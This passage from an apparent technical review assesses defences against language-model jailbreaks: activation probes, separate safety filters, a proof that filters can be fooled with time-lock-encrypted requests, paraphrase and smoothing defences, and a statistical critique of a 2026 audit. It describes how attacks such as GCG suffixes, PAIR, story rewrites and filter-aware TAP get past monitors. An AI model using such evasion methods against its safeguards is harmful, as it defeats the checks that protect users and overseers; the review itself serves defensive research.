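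Windows made results worse on a second task, in which the model had to decide whether an answer agreed with the long passage before it. Checking at every 256th token lowered the AUROC on long inputs from 0.607 to 0.562, because most of the checks came before the answer, when there was nothing to compare with the passage. This task was about factual errors, but the same problem would arise with a prompt that becomes harmful only when its last sentence is added.

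Ronchetti's tests used two models with about 4 billion parameters and prompts of up to about 6,500 tokens. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts kNNGuard would block.

### Monitors that reuse the chatbot's computation

The chatbot has to process every prompt anyway, so a monitor that reuses the chatbot's internal states needs the least extra computation. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic on prompts seeking information about biological weapons, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their simplest monitors are linear probes, which multiply the numbers in each token's internal state by fixed weights and add the results to give the token a score. They also retrained a copy of the chatbot's last layer as a classifier.

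The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that would add 25% to the computation, and the best probes did better than one that would add 2%. Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret, so the paper gives only illustrative figures for the computation its own methods would add, about 4% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for a probe.

How a probe combines its token scores turned out to be crucial. A probe that used the average over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it is particularly weak on long inputs. Their remedy was a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest token:

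Eₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × Eₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the probe uses the highest value of E anywhere in the prompt. Suppose ordinary tokens score 0.1 and the 16 tokens of a harmful request score 0.9. In a 6,000-token prompt, the plain average is 0.102, compared with 0.1 for a harmless prompt. The moving average reaches 0.85 after four tokens of the request and almost 0.9 by the end of it, wherever the request is. Like windowed perplexity, this method picks up short stretches of a long prompt, but it scores meaning rather than how unusual the text is, so fluent text doesn't automatically escape detection.

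Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much harder test of length in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes, in most cases only on short prompts, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then placed harmful requests before, after or between whole codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
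|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a filter | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

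Averaging failed almost completely on long prompts, as expected from the arithmetic. The moving average found nearly all the attacks but flagged too many harmless prompts. The most useful design calculated a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and used the highest one. It missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, although it had not been trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

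The 1.2% false-alarm rate is low for prompts with hundreds of thousands of windows. In *LongGuard*, separate filters checking 512 chunks had flagged 75% of harmless texts. Taking the highest of many scores therefore need not cause frequent false alarms, if harmful text scores far enough above everything else. The probe also has the advantage of judging each 10-token window in context, because each token's internal state reflects the text before it. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary programming requests. On short, legitimate questions about cybersecurity, the same probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time.

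Kramár and colleagues got the best results for the money by having the probe send uncertain cases to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone. Google has since deployed probes of this kind with Gemini. Determined attackers remain a problem, as the selected probe missed 42% of the harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

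A monitor for AI agents has to handle long sessions as well as long prompts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the company Reflection AI. It keeps a running summary of the session, which it updates at every token, instead of using a fixed window. Its training data had more than a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, so it learned where in a session the harm occurs.

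The monitor detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model reading the same text. Alfano and colleagues set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate sample. Setting them by session matters for long inputs because a longer session has more chances to trigger a false alarm, and the 5% limit covers all of them. The actual false-alarm rate was 5.4% on the main test and 0.6% on 3,217 harmless programming sessions, some as long as a million tokens.

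This monitor and every other method in the comparison still became less accurate as more text came before a chunk. Late chunks also differ in content from early ones, so length may not be the only reason. When the monitor shared the chatbot's chips, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. An extra chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

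If a probe uses the highest score in a prompt, later text can't lower that score. This property would allow *PGuard* to cover suffixes of any length. A probe that averages its scores lacks this property, because every later token changes the average.

### How well filters do against jailbreaks

These long texts mostly contained plain harmful requests. Xin and colleagues instead tested six filters on jailbreaks, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack, but this result is less reassuring because one of the filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt.

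The finding does not depend on PromptGuard, because OpenAI's o3 model also did very well as a filter. When it checked both the prompt and the answer, it let through at most 9% of the samples for any combination of attack and chatbot. It wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless counterparts, compared with 6% for Llama Guard. These harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost one cent per sample, so running it on hundreds of chunks would be slow and expensive.

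Most of the attacks were not designed to avoid filters. When Xin and colleagues changed one attack, TAP, so that it kept revising a prompt until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter, its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without any filter. The changed attack needed about 70% more rounds of revision, but the filter stopped few of the attacks. Monitors that read internal states have been tested less against attacks designed to avoid them. Cunningham and colleagues used attacks aimed at other classifiers, and Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had received no feedback from their monitor. Alfano and colleagues' monitor cut the estimated success rate of those attacks from 8.3% to 0.6%, but at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

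### A proof that some prompts can't be filtered

Better filters might seem to be only a matter of more training. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that there is a limit when the filter has much less computing power than the model it protects. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the classic version, the puzzle consists of a number r and a number n, which is the product of two secret primes p and q. The solution is

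r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The person who created the puzzle knows p and q, and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and extra processors don't speed this up.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it. The attacker then substitutes the puzzle and the encrypted request for the random numbers that a text generator uses to choose its words. No fast filter can tell the resulting prompt apart from the generator's ordinary harmless prompts. The model has time to recover the numbers, solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter does not. More training data can't help, because the filter can't detect any difference between the prompts within its time limit.

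The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. The harmless prompts must also be varied enough to hide the encrypted message. The filter can't use the model's internal calculations, and it must be much faster than the model. In its usual form, this speed condition gives the model t steps and the filter t^ε, where ε is less than 1. If t is a trillion and ε is 0.5, the filter gets only a million steps. The proof therefore may not apply to a filter that is only ten or a hundred times smaller than the model.

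Most importantly, the theorem shows that filtering fails for a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an outside regulator's filter has to work for any model, including one whose developer can't be trusted. That is a fair argument about regulation, but it gives a company little reason to think that some prompts to its own chatbot, which wasn't built this way, are impossible to filter. The paper's small experiments with disguised prompts show gaps in two existing filters, but that isn't evidence that no filter could succeed.

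The proof also doesn't show how hard it is to recognise ordinary harmful prompts. A bare request, a request with a GCG suffix and a request buried in a long report all contain readable evidence of harm, and filters miss them because other text dilutes that evidence or because the filters are poorly trained. The theorem doesn't contradict the certificate for erase-and-check, which doesn't cover disguised requests that the filter can't recognise.

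A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm takes even longer to work out, such as a business plan whose damage appears only years later. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is easy when the harm is easy to recognise, as it usually is in instructions for making a weapon.

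Their conclusion that filters need access to a model's internals favours probes over separate filters. A model that decodes a hidden request has to represent it somewhere in its calculations before it can answer, so a monitor reading those calculations doesn't have to decode the request itself. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe would recognise the decoded request, and a probe that checks only the prompt might finish before the model has decoded it.

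## Does rewording the prompt work better than random noise?

SmoothLLM's random typos damage harmless prompts and leave fluent attacks readable. An alternative is to change whole words. Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on Vicuna, altering 10% of the prompt in each of ten copies. Changing characters cut GCG's success rate from 95% to between 3% and 10%, and PAIR's from 98% to between 72% and 78%. Changing words cut GCG's to between 17% and 26% and PAIR's to between 50% and 60%, so it worked less well against GCG but better against PAIR.

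Random word changes can also ruin a harmless prompt, so several defences instead have a language model reword the prompt, ideally without changing its meaning.

### A single paraphrase

Jain and colleagues tested the simplest form of rewording in 2023. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt, and the chatbot answered the paraphrase. A GCG suffix depends on its exact tokens, and a paraphraser is unlikely to reproduce a string of nonsense exactly.

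| Model | Harmful answers, no suffix | With a GCG suffix | With a suffix, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It made little difference for Alpaca, which answered almost every harmful request even without the suffix. Alpaca's rate of harmful answers fell slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

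Paraphrasing reduced answer quality on ordinary instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, so Vicuna received the answer as its prompt and generated a reply thanking the user for the information.

Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing on short AdvBench requests with 20-token suffixes, and they limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens. That limit would shorten a 6,000-token prompt by at least 98%.

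An attacker can also target the paraphraser. With full access to a Llama 2 paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made it output a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They expected this to be much harder against a paraphraser whose internal workings the attacker can't see.

Because of the loss in quality, they suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried a similar design in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* and abandoned it. Their classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful HarmBench requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks.

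With paraphrasing alone, on the same requests and with no suffix to remove, the attack success rate fell from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, a difference that could easily be chance, and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. A short safety reminder after the user's message lowered the rate more, to 23.3% and 8.0%, and needed no rewriting.

Bayoumi and colleagues used HarmBench because both models already refused more than 99% of AdvBench requests. Most of the other results on rewording come from AdvBench and older chatbots.

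### Seven kinds of rewrite and a vote

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, combined rewriting with a vote. Their defence, Semantic Smoothing, makes ten copies of a prompt and has the chatbot itself rewrite each copy in one of seven ways:

- correct the spelling and grammar
- put the verbs into the past tense
- replace verbs and nouns with synonyms
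- translate the prompt into French
- summarise it
- paraphrase it
- rearrange it under headings

The chatbot then answers every rewritten copy, and GPT-3.5 judges which answers are refusals. The user receives a random answer from the majority side.

A small neural network, called the policy, chooses the rewrites. In training, it received a reward when the chatbot refused an attack or correctly answered a harmless prompt. The training set had only 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless instructions. The policy learned to favour summaries and headings for attacks, and spelling corrections and tense changes for harmless prompts.

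The attacks in this table were all successful against Vicuna-13B without a defence.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instructions followed | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| Ten paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
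| Ten summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Rewrites chosen at random | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Rewrites chosen by the policy | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Semantic Smoothing with the policy beats SmoothLLM on everything except GCG, where the two are almost equal. Voting adds little against fluent attacks, since ten paraphrases did no better than one. If most paraphrases of a jailbreak still work, the majority vote lets the jailbreak through.

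On GPT-3.5, the defence also cut PAIR's success rate from 92% to 28% and AutoDAN's from 58% to zero. Instruction following dropped only slightly, from 60.8% to 58.7%, whereas on Llama 2 it fell from 44.7% to 31.1%.

When the attacks could revise their prompts against the defended Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%. The rates were 76% and 90% with no defence, and 48% and 56% with SmoothLLM.

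The policy is in effect an attack detector, so attackers can try to fool it. If the policy treats a jailbreak like a harmless prompt, it will give most of the copies only light edits, such as spelling corrections. Spelling corrections alone let through 52% of the PAIR attacks and 50% of the AutoDAN attacks. The adaptive tests did not specifically try to fool the policy.

The GCG suffixes were 20 tokens long, and the PAIR prompts shown in the paper are a few sentences each. Ji and colleagues describe most AutoDAN prompts as very long, but don't give their lengths or break down the results by length.

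### Masking words and restoring them

Several of the same researchers tried a method closer to random noise in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024). They hide a random share of a prompt's words, ask the model to fill the gaps, and then have it answer the restored prompt. To defend against jailbreaks, they use ten copies of the prompt and a majority vote.

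When a large share of the words is hidden, the defence deletes the gaps instead of having the model fill them in. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the defence, explains that too few words remain for the model to recover the original meaning.

Self-Denoised Smoothing provides certificates only for text classification. They guarantee that the model's label for a film review (positive or negative) or a news item (its topic) will stay the same after an attacker replaces some words. The masking bound still applies because the repair comes after the masking. With 5% of the words replaced, Self-Denoised Smoothing raised certified accuracy by 11.5% on reviews and 26.3% on news compared with masking alone. It hid 70% of the words in the reviews and 80% in the news items, so these gains came from deleting the gaps rather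 than filling them. The certificates required 500 copies of each text.

There is no certificate for jailbreaks, either here or for Semantic Smoothing, as Pratap and colleagues also note.

Ji and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B using 50 AdvBench requests. They counted a defence as successful only if the chatbot recognised the request as harmful and refused it, so a reply that the prompt made no sense counted as a failure. This rule is sensible, because a defence that makes every prompt unreadable is useless, but it changes the comparison considerably. The results below are for PAIR attacking the defended chatbot directly, with 30% of the characters or words altered.

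| Defence | Recognised and refused | Did not understand | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 50% | 18% | 68% |
| Masking alone | 66% | 8% | 74% |
| Masking and restoring | 68% | 0% | 68% |

Restoring the words removed the confusion but didn't prevent more harmful answers. Filling the gaps in a fluent prompt produces another fluent prompt, which is often still a jailbreak.

The benefit should be greater for harmless prompts, since a confused chatbot can't help the user. The only evidence on harmless prompts comes from classification, where accuracy with 5% of the words hidden stayed within one percentage point of the undefended model's. Nobody tested the defence on ordinary instructions.

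### Disrupting the prompt and repairing it

Lin and colleagues' Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, from May 2026, combines noise and rewriting. It first alters random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy in one of Semantic Smoothing's seven ways. The noise should break a fragile suffix, and the rewrite should return the prompt to normal English, which the chatbot's safety training covers better than garbled text.

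The chatbot responds to all the copies. If it refuses at least half of them, the user receives one of the refusals. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the original prompt.

The next table compares the two methods on Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. In the adaptive column, PAIR revised its prompts against the defended chatbot.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Adaptive PAIR success | Instructions followed |
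|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| Semantic Smoothing, random choice | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 48% | 25.2% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 40% | 30.5% |
| Semantic Smoothing, policy | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

Adding noise helped in every comparison, but choosing the rewrites well helped much more. On GPT-3.5, the full defence reduced PAIR's success rate from 56% to 12% and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 64% to 31%. An adaptive version of PAIR succeeded 16% of the time against the defence. AutoDAN-Turbo was the most successful attack against the defence on three of the four chatbots, but Lin and colleagues didn't test an adaptive version of it.

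On harmless prompts, instruction following fell by only 1.4 percentage points on Vicuna and 2.0 on GPT-3.5. The chatbot answers the original prompt, so the rewrites can't damage the answer, and the loss probably comes from wrongly refused prompts. With Semantic Smoothing, the chatbot answers a rewritten copy, so part of the difference in the last column may come from this and not from the noise.

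The paper calls the defence guaranteed, but its theorem covers only the vote. The guarantee holds only if α, the probability that the chatbot refuses one altered copy, is high enough. The theorem doesn't ensure that α is high for a particular jailbreak, so the defender has to measure it, and an attacker will look for prompts where it is low.

Lin and colleagues also assume that α rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt they alter. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change, so it can't guarantee that α rises at all.

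The paper's explanation of why repair helps is equally uncertain. It treats the rewrite as a further change on top of the noise, although correcting the spelling could simply undo the noise. The paper gives examples where the repaired prompt clearly differs from the original. But in a plot of the model's internal representations of some prompts, the failed defences had moved the prompt farther than the successful ones, so a bigger change isn't necessarily better.

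A faster version uses two copies instead of ten. It took 1.6 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.7 for ten copies and 0.7 for the baseline, and GCG succeeded at most 1% of the time on Llama 2. For a 95% chance of blocking the attack, the paper's bound would require an α of 1.37, which is impossible for a probability. The exact calculation gives 0.78, because one refusal out of two is enough to block the attack.

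The same rule makes the defence more likely to block harmless prompts. If each copy of a harmless prompt has an independent 5% chance of being refused, the two-copy version blocks about 10% of these prompts, and the ten-copy version blocks fewer than one in 10,000. The two-copy version was tested only on attacks.

### The cost of writing the prompt again

None of these defences needs more model calls for a longer prompt, but the model has to generate each rewrite. Models can read many tokens at once but usually write them one at a time, so rewording a prompt takes far longer than inserting random typos.

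The figures in the table are based on ten copies of the prompt for the voting defences, 500-token answers, and rewrites as long as the original prompt. They exclude the judge, which adds ten more calls if it is a language model.

| Defence | Model calls for a harmless prompt | Tokens written, 36-token prompt | Tokens written, 6,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| One paraphrase | 2 | 536 | 6,500 |
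| SmoothLLM | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 20 | 5,360 | 65,000 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 20 | 5,360 | 65,000 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | 21 | 5,860 | 65,500 |

For short test prompts, the rewrites add almost nothing to the computation needed for ten answers. For a 6,000-token prompt, they make up more than 90% of the generated text. Using summaries instead would reduce that share. Disrupt-and-Rectify could also stop each trial answer after a few words, since it only checks whether the chatbot refuses, but the rewrites would still take most of the time.

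Well-placed noise avoids the extra computation. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to learn where to insert punctuation marks in a prompt. The resulting rule edits the prompt once, and the chatbot answers it once. Across 33 open models and 22 kinds of attack, the most common harmfulness score fell from 10 out of 10 to 2. The average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35.

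This is good evidence that character noise can do little damage, at least to short questions, which were the only harmless prompts in the test. Reš and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the rule, and they don't claim it would withstand them. The rule sets edit positions as fractions of the prompt's length, so ten edits to a 6,000-token prompt would be about 600 tokens apart and would usually miss a 20-token suffix.

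### When the meaning is the attack

A defence that rewords prompts has to preserve the meaning of what honest users write. It can do this and still stop a GCG attack, because the suffix works through its exact tokens, separately from the ordinary meaning of the request. But a role-play or an invented scenario persuades the chatbot through its meaning, and a faithful paraphrase preserves the character, the story and the harmful request.

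Paraphrasing can preserve some meaning from a gibberish suffix. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, and it dropped the suffix in only 17. In the other 83, it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as to answer as a poem or computer code. Most GCG attacks still fail after paraphrasing, so this meaning is evidently not enough by itself to make them succeed.

A less faithful rewrite stops more attacks but makes the chatbot follow users' instructions less well. In one of the Semantic Smoothing examples, a user asks for a poem that ends with an exact sentence. GPT-3.5 paraphrases that sentence, so the chatbot never receives the required wording. The averages show the same tradeoff. On Vicuna, spelling corrections kept instruction following at 42.9%, close to the 46.8% measured without a defence, but stopped only about half of the fluent attacks. Summaries stopped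 72% of them but reduced instruction following to 29.1%.

Ji and colleagues say that a summary may remove the fictional framing and leave the harmful request easy to see. Their results partly support this, since summaries let through 28% of PAIR attacks and 28% of AutoDAN attacks, compared with 40% and 52% for paraphrases. When the attacks could adapt, the rates were 38% and 46% for summaries and 64% and 66% for paraphrases.

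The examples are more mixed. In one, a PAIR prompt casts the chatbot as a detective investigating a suspicious death and asks how someone could have committed the murder. Vicuna refuses the summarised version, which drops the detective role but keeps the mystery, and answers the paraphrased version, which keeps the role. In another, a summary of a story about mail fraud retains both the fictional setting and the instruction to begin by agreeing. Keeping such details was consistent with the summarising model's instructions, which were to preserve the original intent and every critical element. Ji and colleagues didn't count how often the framing disappeared, and some of the improvement may come from changing more of the text.

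Summaries might be especially useful for long prompts, because removing harmless text would reduce dilution. But a summary of a 6,000-token report could leave out a harmful 16-token request near the end, which would then reach the model unchecked if the defender answered the original prompt. Answering the summary instead would avoid this, but honest users would lose most of the document they wanted help with.

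Another option is to judge the user's intent before deciding whether to rewrite the prompt. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to reason about a prompt and give it one of four labels, from completely harmless to completely harmful. The model refuses completely harmful prompts and rewrites borderline harmful ones to remove the dangerous part. This takes one extra model call and no voting. The model no longer has to preserve an attack's meaning, but like any safety filter, it must first recognise the attack.

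On six collections of prompts, the largest version let through 1.2% of harmful prompts and refused almost no harmless ones. The test was favourable, though, because four of the collections had also supplied training data, and part of the training reward came from WildGuard, the filter that judged whether rewritten prompts were safe. The test also counted a harmless prompt as refused only if it got the most severe label, so a rewrite that changed what an honest user was asking for didn't count as an error.

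WildGuard also performed poorly on long text in the *LongGuard* tests. Shen and colleagues adjusted the permitted length of a rewrite for prompts between 20 and 200 tokens but used a single limit for all longer prompts, which suggests that they expected mostly short prompts.

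## What happens when the whole attack is ordinary prose?

Defences that delete or scramble text work well on a GCG suffix because the suffix is separate from the request and stops working after small changes. A jailbreak written as ordinary prose may be part of the request itself and may still work after such changes, and its wording is too normal for a perplexity filter to flag.

### When is there still something to delete?

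Some prose attacks are easier to take apart than others.

| Form of the attack | Could a deletion leave the plain request? |
|---|---|
| A story followed by a question | Yes, by deleting the whole story |
| A story before and after the question | Yes, by deleting two long blocks |
| A request woven into the story | Usually not |
| A request reworded to sound innocent | No, because the attacker added nothing |
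| A request spread over several messages | No, because no single message contains it |

Many jailbreaks that people share online are templates: a long story with a space for any question. Suppose a 16-token question follows a 380-token story. Erase-and-check in suffix mode doesn't help, because deleting from the end removes the question first. Deleting from the front would isolate the question within 381 filter calls. Insertion mode, which allows for adversarial text anywhere in the prompt, would need up to 78,471. The guarantee could cover such a prompt, but only with a much larger d (the maximum number of tokens erased) than Kumar and colleagues tested.

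Even when no deletion helps, the filter may still recognise the harm in the full text.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* found that changing a few characters stopped even some of PAIR's fluent prompts, although PAIR's prompts held up better than GCG's.

### The 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences against prose jailbreaks on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They ran the models on their own workstation, without the monitoring that an online service provides. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and wrote some themselves. Nobody tuned the prompts against the defences.

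Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they expected if prose attacks broke it:

- With SmoothLLM, attacks would succeed at least as often as with no defence, however many copies it made.
- With erase-and-check, the success rate would be the same at every deletion depth, and all versions of a prompt would get the same label.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing would restore the attack when it filled in the masked words.
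- Semantic Smoothing would preserve the harmful intent in its rewrites.
- The perplexity filter would detect almost nothing.

The sixth defence monitors whole conversations, so they tested it separately, on attacks spread over several turns.

The audit's 13,800 records overstate the amount of independent evidence. The conversation test supplied 6,000 of them, and most of the other 7,800 are repeated runs of the same 100 prompts on different models and settings.

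The table shows the attack success rates for single prompts.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | OLMo 3.1 | Qwen 3.6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 13.16% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.66% |
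| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 1.2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 11.53% |

No defence came close to stopping the attacks. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence, at least for single prompts. The table supports this, since attacks on Granite succeeded at least 28% of the time with every defence, while four models with no defence refused every attack.

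However, those zeros may be partly due to the prompts. The one the researchers print in full sets up a story and asks only for a short acknowledgement, so a model could go along with it without saying anything harmful. If many of the prompts work this way, the test understates how vulnerable the models are.

### Most of the evidence comes from two models

Without a defence, all 80 successful attacks were on Phi-4 and Granite. The other four models had an attack success rate of zero, so a defence could only leave that rate unchanged or raise it.

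Three of the five defences lowered the attack success rate on Phi-4 and Granite, the models that needed them. The combined rate for the two models was 40% with no defence. It fell to 31.5% with erase-and-check and with the perplexity filter, and to 32% with Self-Denoised Smoothing, but rose to 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 47.3% with Semantic Smoothing. Erase-and-check's overall mean looks unchanged only because increases on DeepSeek, Gemma and OLMo offset the decreases on these two models.

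Those increases are suspicious. Erase-and-check and perplexity filters either block a prompt or pass the original to the chatbot, so neither should turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Yet these two defences account for five of the 11 cases where the success rate was higher with a defence than without one, which the researchers present as defences backfiring.

Some of this could be variation between runs, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and the judge, a version of Llama Guard, may sometimes mislabel an answer. But chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 11 successes in 100. If the true rate was the same in both runs, the probability that all 11 successes would fall in the defended run is about 1 in 2,700. A difference in the software or settings is more likely. For example, the chatbot might have received a shortened prompt instead of the original.

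The perplexity filter gives a rough check on how much the rates vary when a defence does nothing. Its detector never fired, so its results should match the undefended ones, except on the 803 records that a separate token-ratio rule filtered. That rule might explain why Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11%, but not why Gemma's rose from zero to 5%. A change of a few percentage points elsewhere in the table is therefore weak evidence of a defence's effect.

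### How strong are the statistics?

In their audit, Pratap and colleagues report that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, raising the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. The p-value was about 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the defence had no effect.

Their test treats the two runs as if they used different prompts, but the prompts were the same. A paired test, which counts only the prompts whose outcome changed, would be better. The published totals fit a case where SmoothLLM caused 14 new successes and prevented none, which would give a p-value of about 0.0001. They also fit a case where it caused 38 and prevented 24, which would give a p-value of about 0.1.

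The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons. Five defences on the two vulnerable models give ten comparisons. If these were independent and no defence had any effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

One result would remain significant after such a correction. Self-Denoised Smoothing cut the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28% (p ≈ 0.00006). The researchers call SmoothLLM's 14-point increase on Phi-4 the largest effect in the single-prompt tests, but this decrease is twice as large. It calls for some caution because 43 of the 600 runs with Self-Denoised Smoothing ended in errors and are excluded from the rates.

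None of the five mean rates differs significantly from 13.33% by the same unpaired test, so the audit is better evidence that the defences don't reliably help than that they do harm.

Majority voting might explain some of the increases. If a chatbot answers a particular jailbreak 70% of the time, there is an 85% chance that at least six of ten copies will get an answer, in which case the vote will release one. Even if altering the copies has no effect, a vote over ten copies can multiply the average success rate by up to about 1.23. That could raise Phi-4's rate from 24% to about 30%, so voting alone doesn't explain the observed 38%. With seven copies, the maximum multiplier is about 1.25, which is enough to explain Granite's increase from 56% to 62.5% with Semantic Smoothing.

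Pratap and colleagues suggest that the typos weaken refusals in a model that is already close to answering. They predict that more typos would make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

### Why deleting half the prompt changed nothing

The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the researchers deleted an average of about 40, 118 or 198 tokens from the end of each prompt. For each prompt, all the shortened versions also got the same label.

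These are one finding, because erase-and-check uses only the labels to decide whether to block a prompt. If the labels are the same at every depth, the decision is the same too.

The researchers conclude that the attack isn't located in any one part of the prompt. That may be true of many of their prompts, but they can't establish it by deleting text only from the end. If a prompt opens with a long role-play and closes with the request, all three deletions leave mostly role-play. Nobody tried deleting from the front, which might have exposed the request.

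The test also tried only three deletion depths, whereas the full algorithm tries more. It would have missed a prompt that looked harmful only with 75 tokens deleted, although the identical labels make that seem unlikely for most prompts.

The audit's count of missed attacks is a bigger problem. In 283 of the 1,800 records, every version had the label "unsafe". Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version, so it should have blocked all 283. Pratap and colleagues instead count 91 of them as successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. Counting those 91 as blocked would reduce the success rate from 13.16% to about 8.1%. If "unsafe" describes the chatbot's answers and not the filter's labels, the researchers tested something other than erase-and-check.

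They also report no false positives in 93.84% of conversations, but they didn't test the defence on harmless prompts, so this figure is weak evidence of how often false positives would occur in ordinary use.

### Why the perplexity filter found nothing

The perplexity result is much easier to accept. The detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, which cover 100 prompts, six chatbots and five thresholds. If a single reference model measured perplexity, each prompt had the same score whichever chatbot received it. A prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four. The records would then amount to 100 separate measurements, and the true detection rate could be as high as 3%, which would still be too low to be useful.

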